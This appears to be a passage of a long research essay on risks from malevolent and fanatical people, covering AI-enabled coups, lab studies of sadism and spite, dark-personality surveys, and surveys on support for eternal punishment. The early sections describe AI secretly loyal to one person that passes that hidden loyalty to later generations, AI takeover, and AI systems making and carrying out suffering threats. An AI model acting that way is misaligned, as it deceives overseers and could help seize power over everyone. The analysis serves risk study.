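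An AI imperfectly aligned with a cruel ruler's goals could still cause the suffering he wanted. A plan to hurt people may still hurt them despite small errors that could strip a plan for a good future of most of its value. Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent developers to take more risks and ignore more warning signs, which would make an accident more likely.

### AI-enabled coups

Successful coups have often needed surprisingly few soldiers. On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Most soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings, and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, everyone starts to act as if this were true, and soon the army does support them. This rarely works in established democracies, where soldiers are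 loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Forethought describes three ways AI could help one person or a small group seize power. First, a head of state could insist that military robots obey him personally, which Davidson thinks existing American law might allow. Second, the head of an AI company could build AI that is secretly loyal to him and have each generation hide the same loyalty in the next, until the army buys one of these systems. Third, a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10 percent of military robots to be disloyal if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis.

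The report illustrates the danger with an invented official, Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralized American AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they design. The army later deploys drones and tanks with this hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Reeves is not cruel. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, and he promises a "more rational governance structure."

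One objection is that other people will have powerful AI too, and can use it to stop him. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater if a single project is far ahead. Several American companies and China are currently competing, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 74 percent chance that no single power will dominate transformative AI. But competition between companies would do little to stop a president who already had lawful command of a robot army. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

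It is also uncertain how often a successful coup plotter would be malevolent. The fanaticism essay argues that fanatical and malevolent people are more willing than others to attempt coups, though perhaps only somewhat. AI might narrow this difference, because a coup by manipulation needs little bloodshed and could tempt people who would never order soldiers to fire. The essay's concern rests mainly on how differently fanatical and malevolent people would act after taking power.

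### Human takeover and AI takeover

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second among the dangers of AI, behind AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control for themselves. He thought additional work on coups was worth more because they get much less attention. His reasoning is that many people want power, some of them will control very capable AI by default, and once they have seized a country they could keep it for a very long time.

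He did not say which kind of takeover would be worse, leaving that to "various philosophical considerations." Most people care at least a little about others, and a ruler who no longer feared death or rebellion might turn out to be generous. An AI with arbitrary goals might care about nobody, but it would also have no particular interest in making anyone suffer, whereas a human can hate. So human rule might be better on average and worse in extreme cases, and people whose main concern is suffering have to give those cases a lot of weight. But an AI takeover would not necessarily leave the universe empty. Forethought expects that an AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilization, which might contain minds that suffer.

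A coup carried out with AI can also lead to a takeover by the AI. A president who knows that an AI is unreliable will not put it in charge of the army. If he wrongly trusts it, his coup may succeed, and the AI may then remove him. In such cases, Davidson says, better alignment research mostly changes who ends up in power. He concedes that coups would become more likely if everyone knew that alignment had been solved. Arguably, a successful coup would also be some evidence that AI takeover is less likely, since an AI that could have kept the country for itself would have handed it over as instructed.

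### When deliberate harm outgrows accidental harm

Even if all these mechanisms worked, cruelty would still be a minor problem in a world full of accidental suffering. The case for focusing on malevolent people therefore relies on the claim that deliberate harm will become relatively more important as technology removes the harms nobody wants. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* compares deliberate and accidental harm to murder and manslaughter. The law treats murder as worse partly because someone who kills intentionally is more likely to do further harm.

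As a hypothetical example, suppose one actor holds 1 percent of all resources and spends a tenth of them, or 0.1 percent of the total, on minds designed to suffer. The owners of the other 99 percent want nobody to suffer, but they use one part in 10,000 of their resources, or about 0.01 percent of the total, in ways that cause suffering as a by-product. If a given amount of resources produces the same amount of suffering in both cases, the cruel actor causes about ten times as much as everyone else combined.

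The ratio is (s × c) / ((1 − s) × b), where s is the cruel actor's share of resources, c is the fraction of that share spent on suffering, and b is the fraction of everyone else's resources that causes suffering as a by-product.

| Inputs | Cruel actor's spending on suffering | Everyone else's by-product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1% of all resources | 0.0099% | 10 |
| Cruel actor holds 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.01% | 0.00999% | 1 |
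| Cruel actor spends 1% instead of a tenth | 0.01% | 0.0099% | 1 |
| By-product is one part in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.099% | 1 |
| By-product is one part in 100 | 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.1 |
| By-product is one part in a million | 0.1% | 0.000099% | 1,000 |

A tenfold change in any of the three inputs changes the ratio about tenfold, but the by-product fraction matters most because it is so hard to predict. It could fall to almost nothing or rise to several percent. The two sources are equal when the fraction is about one part in 1,000. Today's fraction is almost certainly higher, since animal farming alone uses far more than a thousandth of what humanity produces. The example therefore assumes that people will eliminate nearly all the suffering they now cause unintentionally and will not replace it with suffering among digital workers.

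The formula also leaves out intensity and probability. A mind designed to suffer might suffer far more than one whose pain was a side effect. If it suffered a hundred times as much, the ratio would be 1,000. But the example assumes that the cruel actor is certain to hold that share. If the chance of that ever happening is only 1 percent, and intensity is equal, the expected suffering from cruelty is a tenth of the suffering from by-products.

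### Suffering that nobody wants

Many researchers worry more about futures in which no one is cruel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labor and thinking, people may slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, because voting and consumer choice will count for less. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if every AI were aligned with particular people or groups. He expects the result to look like "growth for growth's sake." If the cheapest digital workers happened to suffer, competition could fill such an economy with them. The by-product fraction in the example would then be whole percentages, and a cruel actor with 1 percent of the resources would hardly affect total suffering.

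This is a serious rival to the malevolence argument. Counting indifference as malevolence does not answer it, because companies under pressure from competitors may use suffering workers even if everyone in charge regrets it, so replacing them would not help. But this kind of suffering should be easier to end through bargaining than suffering that somebody wants. A misaligned AI that cared only about output raises a similar worry, though it would have no regrets and might have no reason to bargain.

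Conflict between AI systems could be worse still. An AI might threaten to create suffering to extract concessions from a rival that wants to prevent it, then carry out the threat to stay credible. It might also become spiteful or vengeful during training, since a reputation for never forgiving can help in bargaining. Such conflict could arise without malevolent people, but they would add to the danger. Althaus and Baumann expect them to make threats more readily and compromise less, and warn that AI systems might inherit these habits. A malevolent ruler could therefore help cause a catastrophic war between AI systems without wanting one.

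## Laboratory experiments on cruelty, spite and punishment

Researchers test whether people will act on a wish to hurt someone by letting them inflict small harms, such as a blast of loud noise or the loss of a euro.

### Sadism

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, asked 71 psychology students to choose among four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs received three live pill bugs in cups labeled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and had to drop them into a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

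Nineteen students chose to kill bugs and another 19 chose to help kill them, so choosing a bug job was no sign of unusual cruelty. Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire did lean toward the crueler jobs, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation in the score. This result is fragile because it was statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for gender and fear of bugs (p = 0.036 with the adjustment, p = 0.10 without). Among students high in sadism, those who took a bug-killing job reported more pleasure than those who avoided it, while among students low in sadism the job made no difference. This pattern held with or without the adjustment.

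In a second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against an invented opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, but the opponent always set the blast to zero. Some students could blast the opponent without doing any extra work, and those high in sadism, psychopathy or narcissism were the most aggressive. The other 39 had to count letters in a page of nonsense text before each blast. The number of times they did this correlated with sadism at 0.40 and with psychopathy at 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person. But with so few students, the gap between 0.40 and 0.22 could easily be due to chance. When the analysis took the other dark traits into account, the link with sadism was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

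The general link between sadism and aggression has much better support. In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) ran eight studies with 2,255 participants, who could blast someone with noise or choose how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food had to eat. The more sadistic participants were more aggressive, even after adjustment for impulsiveness and other dark traits. They were often as harsh toward innocent people as toward people who had insulted them.

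Chester describes one of these experiments in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The researchers told half the participants that their noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been slightly annoying. Sadistic participants enjoyed the aggression only if they thought the victim had suffered. Otherwise they enjoyed it less than other participants did. It was enough for them to believe in the suffering, since they had only the researchers' word for the migraine.

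Soon after the aggression, sadistic participants felt sadder and angrier than the others. Chester compares this to a hangover and suggests they might look for another victim to relieve it.

A newer study by Jill Lobbestael and colleagues distinguishes enjoying cruelty from choosing it. They gave similar bug and noise tasks to 120 people in Maastricht, most of them students. Dolan (2025) reports in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* that 11 percent felt more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20 percent after blasting someone with noise. Coldhearted participants enjoyed the grinding more but did not grind more bugs. *I Like It Because It Hurts You* (Sassenrath, Keller and colleagues, 2024) found sadistic pleasure beyond students, in samples that totaled 2,653 people and included police officers. However, the study measured how participants reacted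 to victims, not whether they would harm anyone themselves.

### Destroying other people's money

Economists study spite with real money and without deceiving the players. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) had 40 students at Tilburg University earn money by rating magazine advertisements. The students played in anonymous pairs for eight or ten rounds, and in each round a player could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings. Doing so earned the player nothing and cost nothing, so the game tests for nastiness but not for spite in the strict sense.

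Players destroyed their partners' money in 8.5 percent of decisions when the partners could see who had done it. In another version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so partners could not tell who was responsible, and the share rose to 39.4 percent. Players who had earned little were no more destructive than the rest, so envy does not explain the result. With only 20 pairs, however, the exact percentages are not reliable.

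*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews later experiments that added a price for destruction or let only one of the two players destroy.

| Version of the game | Who could destroy | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Free, with an alibi | Both players | 39.4% of decisions |
| Free, without an alibi | Both players | 8.5% of decisions |
| Costly, played once, with an alibi | Both players | 25.8% of players |
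| Costly, played once, without an alibi | Both players | 10% of players |
| Costly first strike that disables the other player | Both players | 77.8% |
| Costly first strike that disables the other player | One player | 0% |
| Free, played online by Americans | One player | 11% |

The first-strike games suggest that fear causes much of the destruction. A player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. Most players did this when the partner could have done the same to them, and nobody did when the partner was harmless. In a simpler version by another team, about half of players attacked a partner who could attack them, and 4 percent attacked a harmless one. In two other experiments, however, 11 and 15.5 percent of players destroyed the money of someone who could do nothing to them. The best estimates of the share of people who act from pure nastiness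 therefore range from almost zero to about one in six.

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found a higher rate of destruction, about 30 percent of cases. This average includes destruction driven by fear, revenge and anger at unfair treatment as well as by nastiness. They found no sign that journals had favored studies with more destruction. In the games closest to Abbink and Sadrieh's, people destroyed less often when they had to pay for it, which fits the idea that cost restrains spite.

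Hostility between groups makes destructive behavior more common, but it may do so only when peers set the example. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which adolescents in eastern Slovakia could destroy money belonging to a Roma person or to someone from their own ethnic group. Those who saw their peers act destructively were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim was Roma. When the peers were peaceful, this discrimination virtually disappeared.

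### Punishing the generous

Punishment can look like justice while serving other motives. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students played in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens and could contribute any number to a common project. Each token contributed earned 0.4 tokens for every member of the group, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned the most by contributing nothing. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could spend one token to take three away from another player. Each group played ten rounds.

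Players punished free riders, but in every city some also punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. Students in Boston rarely did this, while players in some other cities punished generous players as harshly as free riders. Cities with more of this punishment tended to have lower average contributions, with a correlation of −0.90. Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens.

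Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of generous players. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish generous people in the next, even though they could not know who had punished them. Other motives could also explain it. For example, a player who wanted to finish ahead of the others could gain by punishing anyone, because each token spent on punishment destroyed three of the target's. The game is therefore poor evidence that people enjoy others' suffering, though it does provide good evidence that people seeking revenge punish the wrong targets.

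Players punished generous players more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Sixteen cities are too few to show that a weak rule of law causes this punishment, and National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* warns against linking it to a lack of democracy. China scores poorly on political freedom, but the students in Chengdu seldom punished generous players.

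### Punishment the offender never notices

Most punishment both hurts offenders and teaches them a lesson, so it is hard to know which the punisher wants. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated the two motives by letting people pay for punishment that the offender would never learn about. People paid for it even though it could not deter the offender from doing wrong again. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating a purely retributive motive.

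Some psychologists think deterrence still explains such behavior. McCullough's answer in *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) is "deterrence." Krasnow et al. (2016) discuss a similar explanation for why bystanders punish. People may have evolved to punish because it discouraged others from mistreating them, and may still punish in artificial settings where it has no such effect. This could explain why people have the urge, but it wouldn't change what they want in the moment. An urge that evolved for deterrence might also persist in a ruler who had no opponents left to deter.

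Revenge seems to feel good, but only modestly. Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik (2026), in *Sweet or Bitter?*, pooled 98 samples with 14,238 participants and found a correlation of 0.19 between revenge and positive feelings. The pleasure faded with time. Revenge against another group felt better than revenge against an individual, which is worrying in a leader who sees politics as a struggle between peoples.

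Learning relevant facts can reduce people's wish to punish. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Japanese government asked businesses to close temporarily, and some stayed open. In an experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, people gave up money to reduce donations to these businesses. When they learned that a business followed safety rules or was close to bankruptcy, the extra punishment disappeared. This gives some support to the idea that reflection can reduce cruelty, at least in people willing to consider excuses.

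### Boredom, habit and company

Small changes in circumstances can bring out cruelty or suppress it. In an experiment described by The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 129 people watched either a dull film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Each had a coffee grinder and three maggots with names, and could shred the maggots. Thirteen people tried to, 12 of whom were watching the waterfall. Boredom clearly mattered, but most people left the maggots alone, so character probably mattered too.

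Practice may also create a taste for cruelty. In a bug-grinding experiment cited in the review *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, researchers told participants to start by grinding either one bug or five. Starting with five led to a more favorable change in mood. This may be relevant to guards and interrogators, who often begin by following orders.

People also behave worse when they can share the blame. Bauer et al., in *Nastiness in Groups*, studied more than 10,000 people, including students, adolescents and representative samples of adults. Destruction rose from roughly 4 to 13 percent when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to an individual. It fell markedly when others could see each person's choice or when people had to justify their choices in discussion. A cruel bureaucracy also spreads decisions across a group and hides individual choices, since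 each official handles only part of the work.

Kindness can be just as easy to produce. In another experiment in Jeon and Mago's review, 22 percent of participants destroyed money if they had not hugged beforehand, and none did if they had. Such a simple intervention would be unlikely to reform a dictator, but the size of the effect suggests that much of the nastiness seen in laboratories is not deep-seated.

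### From students to rulers

Students do not seem unusually nasty. Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratories. In one study in southern Namibia, for example, 32 percent of livestock herders paid to reduce another person's income, with a rate of 40 percent where grazing was poor and 23 percent where it was better. Of those who destroyed money, 16 percent also gave more than the median in a game where players contribute to a common fund, so the same person can be both generous and destructive.

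A bigger problem is that rulers are few and highly unusual. Even a sample of 2,000 ordinary people is unlikely to include anyone resembling Stalin. The traits that matter most might be so rare that these experiments miss them, or they might be common but harmless in people without power.

Small stakes make the percentages hard to interpret, and none of them measures the share of people who would torture someone if they could. Someone who destroys 80 cents of a stranger's money might be horrified by the idea of breaking the stranger's arm. Researchers have found that people destroy only slightly less when the money is real than when it is imaginary, but the real sums were still modest.

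The experiments are more informative about what restrains people. Players destroyed less when they had to pay, when others could see them and, in Abbink and Sadrieh's game, when the victim could retaliate. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce and no rivals would face none of these restraints. But he would also have less to fear, and fear drove most of the destruction in the first-strike games. Complete security might therefore make a ruler less destructive if he acts out of fear, but more destructive if he is sadistic.

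The largest gap in this evidence is that the sessions are short. Over decades in power, a ruler could grow bored with cruelty or need more of it, but no experiment has tracked a sadistic person's pleasure for anything close to that long.

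## Surveys of how common dark traits are

Questionnaires can reach millions of people, but they record only what people say about themselves. Psychologists have used them to estimate how many people score high on the dark factor (D), how many would count as psychopaths or narcissists, and how dark traits vary between countries.

### How a dark-factor questionnaire works

Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, the psychologists who proposed D, also built the standard way to measure it. In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (2019), they started with 184 statements from existing scales for 12 dark traits, including greed, spitefulness and sadism. They tested these on about 159,000 visitors to a public website and kept the ones that best reflected what all the scales had in common, which produced questionnaires of 70, 35 and 16 statements.

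People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the short version, half the statements are dark, such as "People who mess with me always regret it," and half are decent, such as "It is hard for me to see someone suffering." The researchers reverse the scale for decent statements, so strong disagreement counts as 5. Otherwise, people who tend to agree with everything would look malevolent. The score is the average of all the answers. Someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every decent one, but never strongly, would score 4.0. According to *What is malevolence?*, about 3 percent of the more than two million people who have taken the test online score 4.0 or higher.

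The scores predict behavior to some extent. In one experiment, participants could skip a tedious letter-counting task by reporting that two coin tosses had both come up heads, and nobody checked. Scores on the 16-item version correlated with cheating at 0.36. In another, 537 people divided real money with a stranger and could give up some of their own share to reduce the stranger's. The correlation was 0.23, so D accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in spiteful behavior.

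The choice of statements may partly explain this weak link. All three statements that the short version takes from sadism scales are ones a decent person would agree with, such as "Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable." An indifferent person and a cruel person could both disagree with that statement and get the same score. The short version also leaves out narcissism, greed and entitlement, which the full version covers.

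### Who would go to hell to make others suffer

The largest public data set for the 16-item version covers more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. *What is malevolence?* reports how many of them gave the dark answer to particular statements, without adjusting for how well they represented their countries.

| Statement, paraphrased | Dark answer | Mild | Strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
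| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I joined them in hell | Agree | 10.3% | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| I would take one punch so that someone I disliked got two | Agree | 13.4% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| I would be very uncomfortable hurting people | Disagree | 8.2% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| I find it hard to see someone suffer | Disagree | 7.6% | 3.8% | 11.4% |

Few of the nearly 17 percent who agreed with the first statement can have meant it literally, since that would take spite so extreme that they would accept eternal torment to hurt someone else. Someone who doesn't believe in hell sacrifices nothing by agreeing to go there, and the statement may just be a way to express strong anger.

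The statement also does not specify who should suffer. A respondent might have been thinking of an abusive parent or a war criminal, in which case the wish would be closer to revenge or retribution than to sadism. In a large German household survey in 2021, about 12 percent of people said they take revenge when seriously wronged, so ordinary vengefulness could explain much of the agreement. Althaus and his co-authors want researchers to ask respondents how they understand such statements.

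Careless answers probably explain little of the 16.7 percent figure. If 5 percent of respondents answered at random, two-fifths of them would agree or strongly agree, which would account for about 2 percentage points. Althaus and his co-authors also think people are more likely to hide such wishes than to invent them. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people want somebody to suffer, but poor evidence of how many are sadists. Someone with a grudge against one person would matter for the long-term future mainly if they gained great power and came to hate a whole group in the same way.

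### Is the dark factor a new trait?

Most personality psychologists describe people using the "Big Five" traits, one of which is agreeableness, a tendency to be kind, trusting and cooperative. A rival six-trait model, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Critics suspect that D is mostly a new name for low agreeableness and low honesty-humility.

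Some of the statements support this suspicion. One is that it is better to be humble and honest than important and dishonest, which is almost a definition of honesty-humility. *Psychometric Properties of the Assessment of D*, a thesis on the German version, used honesty-humility to test the questionnaire's validity. The 1,157 participants' scores on the two measures were related, as they should be if D is valid. But if a good test of D must correlate with honesty-humility, it is reasonable to question what D adds.

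Defenders of D reply that it captures a willingness to harm others, whereas greed is central to low honesty-humility. Data from Moshagen and colleagues give this some support. In a sample of 77,218 people, D accounted for 81 percent of what the statements about spitefulness had in common, 75 percent for those about sadism, and only 53 percent for those about greed. Critics could answer that low agreeableness already covers the willingness to harm, so the two older traits together might capture everything D does.

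Another reply is that D includes the beliefs people use to justify harming others. Scientific American's *The Dark Core of Personality* lists "I honestly feel I'm just more deserving than others" among the statements most closely tied to D. Agreeableness and honesty-humility describe behavior and feelings more than beliefs. But in the 2019 study, D correlated at about 0.9 with the belief that the world is a ruthless competition, which makes it hard to tell the trait from the belief that is supposed to justify it.

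Better evidence supports the idea that dark traits share a common core, whatever it is called. Among 74,477 people, one factor explained 27 percent of the variation in answers to 162 statements, and none of the 13 other factors explained more than 3 percent. However, the researchers had first removed statements that fit poorly with the rest, which makes a common core look stronger. They left the comparison with agreeableness and honesty-humility to later research.

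Resolving this dispute would not change how many people say they want others to suffer, but if the critics are right, decades of research on the older traits would also apply to malevolence. *Screening for Dark Personalities* presents the Short Dark Tetrad, a questionnaire that measures cruelty separately from selfishness, with seven statements for each of the four traits. When its developers tested a larger pool of statements on 868 people, the sadism statements formed their own group. A separate sadism score is more useful than a combined one for identifying people who might want suffering for its own sake.

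### Psychopathy

Estimates of how many people are psychopaths depend heavily on the test. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 people in total and estimated a prevalence of 4.5 percent. Estimates from the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent.

| Samples or people | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
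|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Clinical checklist | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other tests | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of organizations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The lowest rate comes from the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and its short version. For the full checklist, a clinician interviews the person, consults their records and gives a score from 0 to 40. A score of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. Psychologists developed the checklist in prisons, where about 16 percent of North American men reach that threshold. It suits business leaders and politicians less well, because some of the points are for juvenile delinquency, violating parole and committing many kinds of crime, and a callous person who has never broken the law can't earn them.

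The other tests are mostly questionnaires, and some of their thresholds largely determine the result. Several studies counted people as psychopaths if they scored at least two standard deviations above the average of the group used to calibrate the test. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of people score that high. A higher rate therefore shows that a sample has darker traits than the calibration group, but not that psychopaths are a natural category. Other studies used a computer to sort people into clusters and counted everyone in the cluster that best matched the psychopathic profile as psychopaths.

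Strict definitions can also keep the rate low. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to 682 people. Each required several personality traits to be at least one standard deviation from the sample's average. All six gave low rates, which is expected, since few people are unusual in several specific ways at once.

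The figure of 12.9 percent for organizations is weak evidence that psychopaths rise to senior positions. It comes from only three studies, with 668 people in total, and each study used a different test. One covered 203 American managers and executives, another covered 261 Australian purchasing and supply professionals, and the third covered 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency, almost half of them in low-level jobs.

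University students, who hold no power, also had a high rate. Nearly all of the student samples filled in questionnaires, while clinicians assessed most of the community samples, so the difference in tests may explain part of the gap. When Sanz-García and colleagues considered both factors together, the type of sample still mattered, and the type of test fell just short of statistical significance. With only 16 samples, though, the two effects are difficult to separate.

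These differences matter when a small group controls something powerful. If ten leaders were drawn at random from the population, the chance that at least one was a psychopath would be 11 percent at a rate of 1.2 percent, and 37 percent at a rate of 4.5 percent. At the rate for organizations, the chance would be 75 percent. Even by the lowest estimate, there would regularly be psychopaths among the leaders of the world's many governments and large companies.

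### Narcissistic personality disorder

The two American estimates for narcissistic personality disorder, 6.2 and 1.0 percent, differ only because of how many symptoms had to cause trouble for a person to be counted. *What is malevolence?* describes work by Winsper and colleagues, who combined the lower figure with those from other surveys and estimated a rate of 1.9 percent (confidence interval 0.1 to 5.6 percent).

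Requiring that symptoms cause distress or impairment makes sense for a doctor deciding whom to treat, but it excludes many of those who matter most for assessing the danger from powerful people. A politician who considers himself a genius, exploits his staff and is pleased with the results may have no distress or impairment to report. Without this requirement, the rate would be higher than 6.2 percent.

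Althaus and his co-authors argue that a rate of 6.2 percent should be noticeable in everyday life. They suggest that readers who find it too high may have unknowingly avoided narcissists or may be bad at recognizing them. This is possible, but it is weak support for the estimate, because one could defend almost any number this way. Narcissists also vary in how dangerous they are, since people can crave admiration without wanting anyone to suffer.

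### Differences between countries

Corruption and violence might teach people to be ruthless. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with the D scores of 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and 144,576 people in the 50 US states. It combined corruption, inequality, poverty and homicide rates from 2000 to 2004 into an index. These conditions came about 20 years before people took the test, so the test-takers' own personalities are less likely to have caused them.

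People in places with worse conditions tended to score higher on dark traits. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* gives Indonesia and Mexico as examples of high-scoring countries and Denmark and New Zealand as low-scoring ones. Within the United States, scores were higher in Nevada and Louisiana than in Utah and Vermont. The effects were small, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*, but stronger among younger people and in individualistic societies.

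The word "explain" in the study's title is too strong, because corrupt and violent places also differ from peaceful ones in wealth, schooling, religion and other ways that could affect the scores. The researchers did not know how long people had lived where they took the test. The participants were volunteers, and people who seek out an online personality test in a very poor country are probably unlike most of their neighbors. The large number of participants does not solve these problems, because the study still compares 183 countries or 50 states.

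People in different countries may also use the questionnaire differently. Most people reject most dark statements, so a respondent who keeps choosing the middle option, out of habit or because the wording is unclear, raises the national average without being any nastier. The statement "It is hard for me to see someone suffering" may mean something different to a person who sees suffering every day.

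If the differences are real, they could matter even though they are small. Suppose D scores follow a bell curve and bad conditions raise the average by a fifth of a standard deviation. The share of people scoring more than two standard deviations above the original average would then rise from 2.3 to 3.6 percent, an increase of more than half. The University of Copenhagen quotes Zettler as saying that reforms against corruption and inequality may reduce dark traits in future generations. That is plausible, but establishing it would take evidence from actual reforms.

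A similar pattern appears across political systems. *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey by Craig Neumann, Scott Barry Kaufman and Leanne ten Brinke of 247,981 visitors to a personality website in 75 countries. People in full democracies reported lower levels of the dark triad traits than people in autocracies, even after adjustment for age, education and income. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether autocracy makes people more ruthless or ruthless citizens make autocracy more likely. If both happen, a malevolent ruler could leave behind a population more willing to accept another.

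## Surveys of support for extreme and eternal punishment

Agreeing that one would go to hell to make others suffer doesn't specify who should suffer or for how long. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed people directly on whether anyone should suffer forever, and how much of humanity deserves to.

### The six-country survey

The researchers asked 3,082 adults, recruited online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, to rate three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if there is no hell, or if hell ever comes to an end, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever." The second was that the respondent would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever." The third was that the world should have such a system.

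To count as what the researchers call "consistent and concerning," a person had to give two more answers besides agreeing. When asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain, the person had to choose "Forever," the last of 11 options, which ran from "Not at all" through minutes and hours to millions of years and then "Forever." The person also had to say, on a slider from 0 to 100 percent, that at least 1 percent of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves unbearable pain forever.

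The analysis covers only the 1,084 participants who passed two attention checks, said they had answered with complete honesty, gave a plausible age and did not contradict themselves about what people deserve. The researchers counted it as a contradiction if the share of humanity a participant said deserves an extremely happy life and the share they later said deserves eternal pain added up to more than 110 percent. The extra 10 points allowed for bad arithmetic and for people who changed their minds but could not go back to their earlier answer.

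| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: other four countries | Met the full rule: US, UK and Pakistan | Met the full rule: China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Over half of respondents said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7 percent, which is more than half a billion people.

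People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism, with a correlation of 0.25. To avoid measuring the same thing twice, the researchers chose a sadism scale with no statements about people deserving to suffer. Wanting to create hell also correlated with agreement with several statements meant to capture fanaticism, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.37. The highest was for the statement that society should always uphold the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree. Another statement was that some people, texts or traditions are always correct and nobody should ever doubt them.

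These correlations fit the theory that sadism and fanaticism both contribute to the wish for extreme punishment, but they are modest. A correlation of 0.25 means that sadism accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in people's answers, which implies that many people who endorsed hell were not especially sadistic. Part of the link with fanaticism may come from people who agree with whatever they read, because agreeing was the fanatical answer to every statement the essay quotes.

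### Careless answers

Excluding two-thirds of a sample is drastic, and the losses were uneven across countries. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani participants met the criteria, the lowest rate of any country. The people who remained may differ from those excluded in education, patience or command of the survey's language, so even a sample that began as representative of each country could have become unrepresentative.

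Random clicking cannot explain the results. Someone who answered at random would have a three-in-seven chance of agreeing with a given statement and a one-in-eleven chance of choosing "Forever," and would almost always put the slider at 1 percent or more. About 4 percent of random responders would therefore meet the full rule, well below the 11 to 25 percent of respondents who met it for the statement about creating hell.

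The researchers also repeated the analysis with different exclusions. One version kept only 748 people, who also had to be fluent in the survey's language, give two shares that didn't contradict each other, and write serious answers to open questions. The results were similar, though somewhat less retributive. Another version applied no filter and counted everyone who reached the relevant questions. The share who met the full rule was again about the same.

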